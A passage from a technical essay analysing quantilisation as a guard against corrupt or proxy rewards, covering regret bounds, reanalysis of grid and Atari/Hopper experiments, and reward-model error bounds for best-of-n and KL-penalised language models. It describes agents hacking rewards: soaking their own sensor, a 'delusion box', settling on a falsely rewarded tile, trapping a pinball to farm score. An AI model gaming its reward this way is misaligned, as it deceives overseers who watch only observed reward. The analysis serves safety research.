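The general agent has the same problem. Its rule against overlapping sets prevents many routes to one shower from dominating the draw, but each of the 99 showers can still support its own policy. Designers could also lower ε by recording the robot's position in the kitchen to the nearest centimetre. If the kitchen is a good place to be, this makes the robot safer, because it becomes much more likely to draw the kitchen. But it would be odd for a safety argument to depend on how precisely the robot's position is recorded.

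Taylor's version avoids this by giving each option a weight. If a person would spend 0.1% of the time in the shower, the 99 showers together get a weight of 0.1%, and a quantiliser with q = 0.1 still chooses a shower at most 1% of the time. The designers have to choose the weights, whereas a uniform draw implicitly gives every option the same weight.

With infinitely many states, designers have to choose how to weight them. Everitt and colleagues list infinite state spaces as an open problem, partly because their agent visits every state and then samples from a finite set. A uniform distribution over a continuous range exists, but it depends on which variable describes the states. Suppose a robot can cross a one-metre gap at any speed from 1 to 10 metres per second, and its sensor fails above 9. Its options can be described equally naturally by speed or by crossing time, which runs from 0.1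 to 1 second. A uniform draw over speeds lands in the faulty range 11% of the time. A uniform draw over crossing times lands there 1.2% of the time.

Taking the base distribution from human behaviour settles the question but creates a practical difficulty. Carey points out that a quantiliser usually has only a sample of demonstrations, not the distribution they came from. Suppose people choose a harmful, high-scoring option one time in 10,000, and the designers collect 1,000 demonstrations and keep the top ten. This makes q = 0.01, for which Taylor's limit on the chance of harm is 1%. In about 90% of such collections, the harmful option doesn't appear at all. In most of the others, it appears once and is among the ten demonstrations the agent imitates, so the chance of harm is 10%. The 1% limit holds on average over all the collections the designers might have made, but it can fail for the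 one they have.

### Exploring without getting hurt

The simple agent has to visit every state before it draws one, which works only because an easy environment has no traps. If the floor has a hole that the robot can't climb out of, the tour must include that hole. If the robot falls in early, it never finishes the tour, and if it falls in last, it can't leave for the state it draws. The regret can be as high as 1 per step whatever the threshold, even if every reward reading is correct.

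A random walk can also take a very long time. With A actions and a longest necessary journey of D steps, Everitt and colleagues' general upper limit on the expected time to reach a given state is 4D × A²ᴰ. Most environments take far less time than that, but some do need exponential time. For example, suppose a robot must pass through ten doors in a row, and at each door one of five actions leads through while the other four send it back to the start. A robot that knows the way needs ten steps, but a random walk takes about 12 million on average, which is 141 days at one step per second.

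The long-run average does not show any of this. Suppose the agent explores for a million steps without reward and then loses 0.06 per step. After two million steps its average loss is 0.53, and it takes 94 million steps in total for the average to fall to 0.07. If the agent breaks something valuable while exploring, the long-run average also leaves out that loss, unless the damage lowers the agent's later rewards.

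Much of this is avoidable, since the proof doesn't require a random walk or even a complete tour. The agent can head for places it hasn't seen and stop once it has found enough acceptable states. The formula 1 − δ(1 − m/K) still holds if K is the number of acceptable states found so far. With one corrupt state, an agent that has found 20 states with observed rewards of at least 0.95 can stop and limit its regret to 0.10. The designers can also confine the search to rooms they know to be free of holes.

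Taylor's quantiliser may not need a tour if the designers can already rank the options in the base distribution. Falling into a trap is then a hidden cost that Taylor's inequality limits like any other. Vanessa Kosoy planned to extend quantilisation in Markov decision processes to agents that learn about their environment as they go. She expected this to help somewhat with traps if the reference policy has only a small probability of falling into one.

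### How bad a corrupt state can be

In the worst case of the proof, a corrupt state is worth 0, which is the bottom of the scale. But a robot in the wrong place might flood the house. Suppose that ordinary states are still worth between 0 and 1 but a corrupt state can have a true reward of −L. The chance of drawing one is at most ε/x, so the expected true reward is at least

(1 − x)(1 − ε/x) − Lε/x = 1 + ε − x − ε(1 + L)/x.

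The last two terms again have a fixed product, so the best choice is x = √(ε(1 + L)), which guarantees a reward of

1 + ε − 2√(ε(1 + L)).

| Possible loss L, at ε = 0.001 | Threshold δ | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.968 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.955 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.895 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.682 | 0.37 |
| 249 | 0.5 | About 0 |

If switching the robot off is worth 0, then at L = 249 this guarantee gives no reason to switch it on. To guarantee 0.9 with losses that large, the designers would have to reduce the corrupt fraction to one state in 100,000.

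The formula is somewhat pessimistic because it assigns every honest state a value of exactly δ. Taylor's version is less so. A state with a reading of 1 and a true value of −249 has a hidden cost of 250, so at ε = 0.001 the expected cost of a uniform draw is 0.25. With evenly spread readings, the guarantee of 1 − √(2b) from the previous section is then 0.29, and it reaches zero only when L is about 499. The designers still have to set a limit on the average harm.

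Rescaling the rewards so that the worst case is 0 would make the original theorem apply. But one unit on the new scale would equal 250 on the old one, so a regret bound of 0.06 would allow a loss of about 15 old units per step, when ordinary rewards span only 1 old unit.

In *When to use quantilization*, Carey thinks a fixed limit on losses is unrealistic for AI in general, because an AI's actions can bring astronomical harms or benefits. A limit may be reasonable for a narrow task in a well-insured building. MIRI notes Taylor's related finding that quantilisers behave poorly when even ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

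### Corruption that responds to the agent

Everitt and colleagues treat the corruption function as fixed. They leave open what happens if the agent's own actions can influence it, and give the example of an agent that builds a "delusion box" around itself that controls the signals it receives.

Adding detail to the description of a state can sometimes turn this case into the fixed one. Suppose the robot has a bucket and can soak its reward sensor in any of 1,000 rooms, after which the sensor reads 1. Each room now counts as two states, one with a dry sensor and one with a wet one. Corruption is fixed again, but half of the 2,000 states are corrupt and the regret bound is 0.91. If the dry readings are evenly spread, a threshold of 0.968 admits 32 dry states and all 1,000 wet ones, so the robot soaks its sensor 97% of the time. Whether corrupt states are rare therefore depends on what the agent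 can do as well as on how well the sensor works.

Everitt and colleagues are more hopeful about an agent that hijacks its own reward channel. They think such policies may be comparatively rare, because overriding a sensor may take a very deliberate sequence of actions. A quantilising agent might then have to give up a lot of observed reward to avoid hijacking, but would often get more true reward than a maximiser. This argument works if the agent samples sequences of actions. If it has five actions and the hijack takes ten particular ones in a row, a random sequence performs it about one time in ten million, and a quantiliser with q = 0.001 at most about one time in 10,000. The argument doesn't work if the agent samples states, because the hijacked states then count in full however hard they are to reach.

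The guarantee also requires the corruption to come before the draw. Suppose a shopping agent picks at random from 32 well-rated sellers, then always buys from the one it picked. If one of the 32 was already dishonest, the agent has a 3% chance of picking it. But suppose instead that each seller is honest until it wins a permanent customer, then sends rubbish while keeping its ratings high. Only one seller ever becomes corrupt, but it is always the one the agent picked. The proofs cover an adversary who knows the agent's strategy, but not one who knows the outcome of the draw. An agent that redraws from time to time limits what such a seller can gain.

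The guarantee also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues ask what happens if this information is corrupt as well as the reward. If a robot picks the kitchen at random but a faulty location sensor leads it to the shower, its good choice doesn't help.

### One draw or many

At ε = 0.001 and the recommended threshold, the simple agent may have a 3.2% chance of drawing the corrupt state and staying there permanently. A company with 1,000 robots that draw independently can expect to lose about 32 and plan for it, but a household with one robot can't spread the risk this way and will have either a good robot or a useless one.

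Redrawing every day spreads the risk without changing the expected loss, but the chance of at least one visit to the corrupt state grows quickly. It is 28% after ten draws, passes 50% at the 22nd, and reaches 96% after 100. Redrawing is clearly better if the robot loses only that day's reward on a bad day, but if a single visit can do irreversible damage, it should draw as rarely as possible, and preferably not at all.

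Lowering the threshold doesn't help much with irreversible harm. Even a robot that ignores its readings and draws from all 1,000 states has a 9.5% chance of finding the corrupt one within 100 draws. For such cases the designers need a limit on the total number of draws, or a way to veto a dangerous state before the robot goes there.

### Harm from several decisions together

Taylor's limit also weakens when an agent quantilises each of a series of decisions separately. MIRI reports that she shows that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

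Suppose a person leaves the back door unlocked one day in 100 and, independently, leaves the alarm off one day in 100. A burglar gets in only when both happen, which is one day in 10,000. Both lapses save time, so a robot rewarded for speed ranks them at the top. If it quantilises each decision separately with q = 0.1, it leaves the door unlocked one day in ten and the alarm off one day in ten, so the burglar gets in one day in 100. Each lapse becomes ten times as likely, but the break-in becomes 100 times as likely. If a harm required six such lapses, it could become a million times as likely.

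Quantilising over whole days fixes this. If the robot ranks complete plans for the day and draws from the top tenth, no combination of choices is more than ten times as likely as it would be for a person.

Taylor gives a cleaner example. An agent names two numbers between 0 and 1, one after the other, and receives their sum as its reward. The base distribution is uniform. If the agent quantilises each choice separately with q = 1/8, both numbers are above 0.875. Only 1/64 of all pairs meet that condition, so the expected hidden cost can be 64 times that of the base distribution. If the agent quantilises the pair as a single choice with q = 1/8, it draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and the expected hidden cost can be at most 8 times that of the base distribution.

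The agent that chooses separately averages more utility, 1.875 against 1.67, but a fair comparison gives both agents the same limit on cost. Under that limit, quantilising over pairs with q = 1/64 averages 1.88, slightly more than choosing separately, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies.

For long tasks, however, drawing from whole plans works poorly, because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, and a small q spread over a long plan leaves the agent very little influence on each decision. Quantilising each decision separately is safe when the hidden costs simply add up. Suppose the unlocked door and the silent alarm each do some damage, with no extra harm from the combination. If each becomes at most ten times as likely, the total expected cost is at most ten times as high, however many decisions there are.

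Taylor warns against assuming too easily that costs are additive. In her example, a program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Unknown to its designers, another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as software. No single choice can become more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, so if costs were additive, no strategy could be more than twice as costly as following the base distribution. Yet one strategy spells out the code of a hostile AI. Taylor says that an agent that quantilised each trade separately wouldn't do this, but anyone who assumed additive costs would have accepted a strategy that did.

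Kosoy's quantilal control uses the additive assumption for a whole Markov decision process. Each state carries an unknown penalty that is never negative, and the total cost is the sum of the penalties along the way, with later ones discounted. The designers supply a reference policy and a limit b on its expected penalty. Let d(s) be the discounted share of time that the reference policy spends in state s, and z(s) the share for the agent's policy. In the notation used here, with O(s) as the reward the agent can see, the reward that the policy guarantees is

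Σ z(s)O(s) − b × max over s of z(s)/d(s).

The largest ratio of time shares replaces the largest ratio of option probabilities, and the new ratio doesn't compound with the length of the task. If the reference policy spends 0.1% of its time in a state and the largest ratio is ten, the agent spends at most 1% of its time there, whether the task takes a day or a year.

In the three-state house, the person steering the robot spent 1% of the time in the shower, 39% in the kitchen and 60% at the dock. With b = 0.02, and ignoring travel, the best policy spends 2.5% of its time in the shower and the rest in the kitchen, which is 2.5 times the person's share of each. It guarantees 0.805 − 0.05, or about 0.76, compared with 0.60 for imitating the person. This policy is the earlier quantiliser with q = 0.4. When travel takes time, the agent can't divide its time freely, and the best policy is no longer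 simply a draw from the top share of some distribution.

This is also why a fast algorithm exists. The shares of time that policies can produce satisfy linear equations, which roughly require an agent to enter each state as often as it leaves. The guarantee is also linear once we add a variable for the largest ratio. Linear programming can then find the best value in polynomial time without listing any policies.

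The additive assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the designers choose what a state records. If the state includes whether the door is locked and whether the alarm is on, "unlocked with the alarm off" is a state with its own penalty. A person is in that state one day in 10,000, so a policy with a ratio of ten is in it at most one day in 1,000, which is the same protection that drawing from whole plans gives. Irreversible harm can also be represented, by a state such as "burgled" that persists once entered.

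But the state has to record every past action that could combine with others to do harm. For Taylor's trading program, that could be up to a million trades, which means more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Even an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states would be too slow with that many, so the designers have to decide in advance which combinations of past actions the state should record.

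## What the experiments found

Few researchers have built a quantilising agent and measured how well it does. Everitt and colleagues ran one in a small grid in 2017, and Carey trained several on two games and a simulated robot in 2019. Both experiments are old and small by current standards. The grid results mostly match what a count of good and bad states predicts, apart from one set of runs with puzzling results. No such count was possible for Carey's tasks, and the results were mixed.

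### One false tile among twenty-five

Everitt and colleagues used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four others are goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9. Every remaining tile gives 0.1, and walking into a wall gives 0. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. The task never restarts, so the agent can stay on one tile indefinitely.

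The experiment tested five agents using the software described in Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, a demo that runs reinforcement learning agents in a web browser. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps in each layout. Two agents used Q-learning, one taking a random action 10% of the time and the other choosing actions by soft-max. The other three were quantilising agents with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The last is the value recommended in the theorem, 1 − √(1/25).

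| Average true reward per step | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Soft-max Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |
| Predicted for quantilising | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

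The ± values are standard deviations across runs. The bottom row is a calculation added here, not a result from the paper. With g goals, the agent has g + 1 acceptable tiles and draws a goal with probability g/(g + 1), so it should average 0.9 × g/(g + 1).

Q-learning found the corrupt tile and stayed there. Its small true reward came from random moves. One random action in five is to stay put, so these moves take the agent off the tile about 8% of the time. If it then lands on tiles worth 0.1, it averages 0.008, close to the 0.009 it earned in two of the layouts. An agent that ignored all its readings and settled on a random tile would have averaged 0.13, 0.16 and 0.22 in the three layouts, more than either kind of Q-learning did.

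The observed rewards don't show this. With four goals, Q-learning's average observed reward was 0.924, and those of the quantilising agents were between 0.915 and 0.926, so anyone who monitored only the observed reward would have thought the agents equally good. The similarity also hides the observed reward that an agent gives up by quantilising. Q-learning lost some observed reward because it kept taking random actions to the end. Without them it would have observed a reward of 1 per step, while a quantilising agent could expect 0.92.

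The three thresholds all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so in the grid as described the same tiles meet all of them, and the three quantilising rows should be repeats of one experiment. The results with two and four goals appear consistent with that. An average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.04. Of the six results, the furthest from its prediction is 0.504 against 0.60, a little over two standard errors away, which isn't remarkable among six comparisons. The large standard deviations are also expected, since an agent that draws once earns either 0.9 or nothing for almost the whole run.

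With one goal, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 gave 0.133 and 0.049, compared with a prediction of 0.45. Everitt and colleagues say that the best threshold varies with the number of goals, but they don't explain why.

### Reconstructing the runs from the averages

We can work out what happened in the individual runs from the published averages, though Everitt and colleagues don't do this. Observed reward is exactly 1 higher than true reward on the corrupt tile and equal to it everywhere else, so average observed reward minus average true reward is the share of time the agent spent on that tile. With two goals and δ = 0.2, for example, that share is 0.934 − 0.594 = 0.34.

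For the quantilising agents, all nine of these differences are whole hundredths, even though the averages have three decimal places. This pattern would appear if each of the 100 runs either ended on the corrupt tile or avoided it. A difference of 0.34 would then mean that 34 runs ended there and 66 avoided it. Dividing the average true reward by the share of runs that avoided the tile gives those runs an average reward of 0.594/0.66 = 0.90.

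| Goals | Threshold δ | Runs ending on the corrupt tile | Number expected | Average true reward in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 46 | 50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 81 | 50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 93 | 50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 34 | 33 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 31 | 33 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 44 | 33 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 18 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 26 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 15 | 20 | 0.90 |

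With four goals, 59 of the 300 runs ended on the corrupt tile, and the theory predicted 60. With two goals, 109 runs ended there, and the theory predicted 100.

In the one-goal layout, the runs that avoided the corrupt tile earned 0.70 per step, not 0.90. The standard deviations agree. If 54 runs earn 0.7 and 46 earn nothing, the standard deviation is 0.35, as published, whereas with a goal worth 0.9 it would be 0.45. The simplest explanation is that the goal tile in these runs was worth 0.7 and the paper describes it wrongly. (An agent that spent a quarter of its time on empty tiles would also average 0.7, but it is hard to see why it would do that only in this layout.)

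A goal worth 0.7 would explain most of the mismatch at δ = 0.8. The goal would fall below the threshold, leaving the corrupt tile as the only acceptable one, so the agent should go there every time. It did so in 93 of 100 runs, but in the other seven it apparently settled on a tile it should have rejected. At δ = 0.5, both tiles are acceptable whether the goal is worth 0.7 or 0.9, so the runs should have split about evenly. A fair draw would send 81 or more of 100 runs to the corrupt tile less than once in a billion tries. This part of the mismatch remains unexplained. The code is public, so rerunning the one-goal layout might reveal the cause.

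If the goal was worth 0.7, the one-goal result is a small example of how using the theorem's threshold can make an agent do worse than if it had picked at random from all the tiles. The designers followed the recommended formula, but no tile with an uncorrupted reward reached the threshold.

The regret bound doesn't guarantee a better result here, because it assumes that high rewards are common, and in this grid they aren't. It requires that at most a fifth of the tiles have a reward below 0.2, but between 80% and 92% of them have a reward of 0.1, depending on the layout. If this requirement were met, the theorem would limit regret to 0.36 with one corrupt tile in 25. In the one-goal grid as described, the best policy earns 0.9 and the quantilising agent should average 0.45, so its expected regret is 0.45, which exceeds that limit.

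The limit happens to hold with four goals. The proof uses the premise only at the threshold, where it requires a fifth of the tiles to show a reward of at least 0.8. The four goals and the corrupt tile make up exactly a fifth of the 25 tiles. The agent's expected regret in that layout is 0.18, half the limit.

Anyone can predict most of these results by counting tiles, so the experiment is better evidence that the software worked than that quantilising is a good idea. Everitt and colleagues chose the ratio of good tiles to corrupt ones, and in a real task nobody knows that ratio beforehand.

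### Three tasks with human demonstrations

In three standard test environments, Carey gave the agent a proxy reward in place of the true one. The quantilisers also used recordings of people doing each task as the base distribution.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far to the right the car is at each step | −1 for every step taken | 901 |
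| Hopper | Average forward lean over the episode | Time survived plus distance travelled | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

In Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley between two hills and has to reach a finish line on the right. The agent trained on the proxy drove up the right-hand hill and stayed there. Crossing the line would have ended the episode and stopped the proxy reward. Carey trained the agent with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, because it performs well when trained on the true reward, while a deep Q-learner gets stuck even then. The failure was therefore due to the proxy rather than a weak learner.

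Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and its proxy reward is the average angle of its ankle. This is a reasonable choice because designers of artificial gaits sometimes reward a forward lean, and leaning correlated with better hopping in the human demonstrations. But the agent that maximised this proxy leaned forward and fell over.

In Video Pinball, the maximiser learned to run up the score with a trick, which is to trap the ball between the two upper-right bumpers and nudge the table to keep it bouncing there indefinitely. Carey assumes that the designers want high scores without this trick, so the true reward subtracts a penalty proportional to the time the ball spends between the bumpers.

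Carey played all the Mountain Car episodes by hand and shared the work on Hopper with a student volunteer, which took them about four hours. (The paper's separate counts for Hopper, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735 rather than 3,835.) The pinball games came from an existing collection of recorded Atari play.

To build a quantiliser, Carey ranked the recorded episodes by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to predict which action the person took in each situation, a method called behavioural cloning. The results cover q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds each. Carey compared these quantilisers with an imitator trained on all the recordings, which amounts to q = 1, and with an agent trained to maximise the proxy.

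The quantilisers got more true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks, but only one clearly beat the imitator. In Hopper, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The value q = 0.01 is also outside the range of 0.125 to 0.5 given in the paper's description of its methods.

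According to the abstract, quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks. It does outperform the maximisers, but not the imitator, which I think is the more important comparison. Maximising the proxy goes badly wrong in all three tasks, and Carey picked Video Pinball because players were known to exploit it, so almost any cautious method would beat the maximisers. Imitation needs no proxy reward, so if a quantiliser can't beat it, the designers have gained nothing by writing down a reward and ranking the demonstrations. With five seeds, though, the "somewhat worse" result could be partly noise.

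### Why the guarantee did not predict success

Only one of the three tasks, Video Pinball, meets the conditions of Taylor's guarantee. Its hidden reward component is the penalty for trapping the ball, which can only lower the total. In Mountain Car and Hopper, the true reward can be better or worse than the proxy by any amount, which makes plain imitation the better choice in theory. Yet the quantiliser did best in Hopper and did worse than imitation in Video Pinball.

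The method worked in Hopper because the human players who leaned further forward also hopped better. The top 1% of recordings by lean were therefore good recordings, and copying them produced a better robot. The experiment was not set up to produce the worst case. If the human players who leaned further had tended to fall over too, the same method would have made the robot worse, and the theory does not rule that out.

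In Mountain Car, the proxy reward rose as q fell, as expected, but the true reward didn't improve on imitation. A player who lingers on the right-hand slope gains proxy reward and loses true reward with every step. I don't know how many of the 901 recordings show players doing this, but ranking by rightward position would favour those that do.

Video Pinball is the more awkward case because the guarantee applies there. A quantiliser with a smaller q copies only the higher-scoring games, so its score should rise regardless of the penalty, but Carey found no clear trend. The networks were evidently not reproducing the games they had learned from, so they did not earn the proxy reward from which the guarantee subtracts the possible hidden penalty.

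A shortage of data may be part of the reason. Of 380 pinball games, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 keeps 38, and one with q = 0.01 keeps about four. That is very little data for learning to play from screen images. In Hopper, q = 0.01 still leaves about 38 recordings, and the task is simpler. For an agent that learns from recordings, a small q also means less training data, an effect missing from the theory, which treats q as a choice about risk alone.

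The network only approximates the behaviour it copies, which Carey names as another source of error. This error can be severe in long tasks. If a network has a 1% chance of making an uncharacteristic move at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one within 100 steps, and it may then be in a situation that no recording covers. Its next action can have a base probability of zero, in which case Taylor's guarantee does not apply.

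The Hopper agents left the base distribution even more directly. The human players had six keys, which let them push each of three joints fully one way, fully the other way, or not at all. The trained network predicted a probability for each of these options, and the robot applied the average. If the network gave a forward push a probability of 60% and a backward push 40%, the robot pushed forward with a fifth of full force, which no player could have done. Strictly speaking, then, the agent with the best result wasn't a quantiliser in Taylor's sense, and it wasn't bound to take each action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution would.

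Averaging of this kind may well help by making a robot move more smoothly. But it means that the success in Hopper is evidence for training on a well-chosen subset of demonstrations, which is useful in itself, and little evidence for the safety guarantee. Carey likewise concludes that quantilisation may help in practice well beyond the cases the guarantee covers, for instance when the proxy is close to the true reward.

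### Related methods and later work

Carey says that Mishra and colleagues (2017) independently rediscovered quantilisation as a way to plan with a learned model of the world. Here the score that may be wrong is the model's forecast of how well a plan will do. An agent that searches hard for the plan with the best forecast is likely to find one whose forecast is wrong, much as a reward maximiser finds the corrupt tile. Carey adds that Mishra and colleagues don't analyse in much detail why the approach succeeds.

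A brief search of preprints found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 with an agent that its makers call a quantiliser. The closest recent work studies how to choose among several answers sampled from a language model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests a pessimistic way of scoring up to 512 such answers and compares it with other methods, including a soft-max rule that chooses partly at random.

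## Small average error instead of few wrong states: reward models for language models

Methods that choose among a language model's sampled answers usually rank them with a reward model, a second network trained on human ratings to predict how good an answer is. The assumption that only a few states are corrupt doesn't suit a reward model, because nearly all its scores are slightly wrong. Nearly every answer therefore counts as corrupt under the definition of Everitt and colleagues. This puts ε close to 1, and their bound then allows any loss.

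Developers can more plausibly claim that the reward model is accurate on average over the answers of a reference model, because they collect ratings on that model's answers and can test the reward model on new ones. The reference model is the language model before optimisation against the reward. A small average error still allows huge errors on rare answers. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation moves a model towards outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

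The calculations below are the author's own, except where a source is named.

### Two limits on the error

Let D(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to a prompt, and Q(y) the probability that the final strategy returns it. The reward model's score is O(y), the true reward is R(y), and the error is Δ(y) = |O(y) − R(y)|.

Suppose the average error under D is a. Taylor's inequality applies to error as well as to hidden cost, so a strategy that makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D has an average error of at most a/q.

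The other limit uses the mean squared error v, the average of Δ² under D. It starts by rewriting the strategy's average error as Σ D(y) × (Q(y)/D(y)) × Δ(y). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares, so

Σ Q(y)Δ(y) ≤ √(C × v), where C = Σ Q(y)²/D(y).

C is the density ratio averaged over the answers the strategy returns, and C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence between Q and D. Every answer a quantiliser keeps has a density ratio of 1/q, so the quantiliser's C is also 1/q and its average error is at most √(v/q).

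For a quantiliser, the density-ratio bound a/q is smaller than the chi-squared bound √(v/q) when q is above a²/v. Suppose two reward models both have a root-mean-square error of 0.1, so v = 0.01, and q = 0.1. The first has bell-shaped noise on every answer, with an average error of about 0.08, so the density-ratio bound is 0.8 and the chi-squared bound is 0.32. The second is wrong by 1 on one answer in 100 and right on the rest. Its average error is 0.01, so the density-ratio bound falls to 0.1, while the chi-squared bound is still 0.32. Capping the density ratio therefore works best against rare, large errors, and the chi-squared bound works best when moderate errors are everywhere.

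### Best-of-n sampling and stopping at a threshold

Few developers run a quantiliser, but many use best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers. Its density ratio is at most n, so its average error is at most na, the same bound as for a quantiliser with q = 1/n.

For the same limit on the density ratio, the quantiliser gets a higher expected score than best-of-n sampling. With q = 0.1, it draws evenly from the top tenth of answers, so its expected percentile is 95. The best of n random draws has an expected percentile of 100n/(n + 1), which is about 91 for n = 10. Best-of-10 reaches a density ratio of 10 only at the very top of the ranking, and about 35% of the time none of its ten answers is in the top tenth.

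More sampling closes most of this gap. If a developer draws 100 answers, keeps the ten with the highest scores and returns one of those at random, the expected percentile rises to 94.6. The density ratio is still at most 10, because the probability that a given answer appears among the 100 is at most 100 times its base probability, and each answer kept has a one in ten chance of being returned.

The developer can do better still with a stopping rule: draw answers one at a time and return the first that scores above the 90th percentile. This is satisficing in the ordinary sense. It is also an exact quantiliser with q = 0.1, because the first acceptable answer is a random draw from all acceptable ones. The rule needs ten draws on average, the same number as best-of-10, and the returned answer's expected percentile is 95.

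The 90th percentile for each prompt is hard to know. If developers instead use one fixed score for all prompts, q varies from prompt to prompt. On a hard prompt where one answer in 10,000 passes, the rule may make a bad answer 10,000 times more likely. Developers can prevent this by limiting the number of draws. If the rule stops after at most n draws and always returns one of them, its density ratio can't exceed n.

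### What a limit on KL divergence misses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. In an earlier example, this divergence was lower for a strategy that made one rare answer 10,000 times more likely than for a quantiliser at q = 0.1. The chi-squared divergence was higher for that strategy, at about 100 compared with 9 for the quantiliser.

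Suppose the reference model gives a worthless answer one time in 1,000, and the reward model gives that answer full marks. Best-of-10 has a largest density ratio of 10, an average density ratio C of 5.3 and a KL divergence of 1.40. A strategy that had to match only one of these figures could return the worthless answer this often:

| What the strategy must match | Worthless answers at most |
|---|---|
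| Largest density ratio of 10 | 1% |
| Average density ratio of 5.3 | 6.6% |
| KL divergence of 1.40 | 29% |

Scores between 0 and 1 at least limit the damage. If scores are unbounded, a KL limit may give no guarantee. Suppose an answer with a base probability of one in a trillion has a score that is too high by a million. Raising its probability to one in 1,000 adds 1,000 to the expected score but produces a KL divergence of only 0.02. If another answer has a base probability of 10⁻²⁰ and a score that is too high by ten billion, raising its probability to one in 100,000 adds 100,000 to the expected score and produces a KL divergence of only 0.0003. The strategy's true reward hardly changes in either case, because it almost always answers as the reference model would.

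This works when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, and under a heavy tail that logarithm grows more slowly than the error. A cap on the density ratio limits the damage whenever the average error is finite, and a limit on chi-squared divergence does so whenever the mean squared error is finite. A limit on KL divergence does so only if large errors are at least exponentially rare.

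Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that under heavy-tailed error, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. Under light-tailed error, relaxing the KL penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high utility. They also measured the tails of existing reward models, which were consistent with light-tailed error. The heavy-tailed result is therefore a warning about rewards that developers may use in future, and it doesn't explain the measured models' failures.

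### How much best-of-n can guarantee

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume a limit on the reward model's mean squared error v for each prompt and compare a method with some better strategy, the comparator. How hard the comparator is to match depends on its average density ratio C, which they call coverage. If one in 25 of the reference model's outputs is correct, the strategy that draws only from the correct ones has a coverage of 25.

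They prove that for any method and any coverage limit from 16 up to the highest possible, there is a case in which the method falls short of the comparator by at least √(C × v)/4. With a coverage C of 25 and a root-mean-square error √v of 0.04, the shortfall is at least 0.05. More sampling can't remove it, because the flawed scores are the only information about quality.

Best-of-n doesn't always get close to this limit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its loss is at most

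C/n + √(n × v),

for rewards between 0 and 1. The first term is the risk that none of the n draws is as good as the comparator's answer, and the second is the chi-squared bound with an average density ratio of at most n. Drawing more answers reduces one term and increases the other. Even at the best n, the worst-case loss shrinks only as the two-thirds power of the root-mean-square error. Developers who cut that error to an eighth reduce the loss to a quarter, where an optimal method would reduce it to an eighth.

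Best-of-n is nearly optimal if the comparator never makes any answer much more likely than the reference model does. A quantiliser has an even simpler guarantee in that case. If the comparator's density ratio never exceeds 1/q, the q-quantiliser's expected score is at least as high as the comparator's, because the quantiliser gets the highest expected score possible under that cap. The comparator's expected true reward can exceed its expected score by at most √(v/q), and the quantiliser's can fall short of its own expected score by at most the same amount. The quantiliser's expected true reward is therefore at most 2√(v/q) below the comparator's.

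If the comparator relies on a few answers with very high density ratios, a level cap is too blunt, and this argument gives only the same two-thirds power as for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic method for this case. Like a quantiliser, it drops every answer that scores below a threshold λ, but it gives the rest a density ratio of (O(y) − λ)/β, which rises linearly with the score. The parameter β sets how cautious the method is. The algorithm estimates λ from one batch of sampled answers, then goes through a batch, accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its density ratio, and returns the first one it accepts.

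With the right β, this method comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. For any fixed β, the guarantee holds no matter how many answers the developer samples, whereas best-of-n gets worse when n is too large. The right β depends on v and on the comparator's coverage, which developers may not know.

The next table compares four rules. Scores are percentiles, and each rule has the same expected score as best-of-10, about 91. The last rule weights answers exponentially by score, which is the optimal strategy under a KL penalty.

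| Rule | Largest density ratio | Average density ratio C | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser, q = 0.18 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.70 |
| Pessimistic rule | 7.3 | 4.9 | 1.49 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.40 |
| Exponential weights | 11 | 5.5 | 1.40 |

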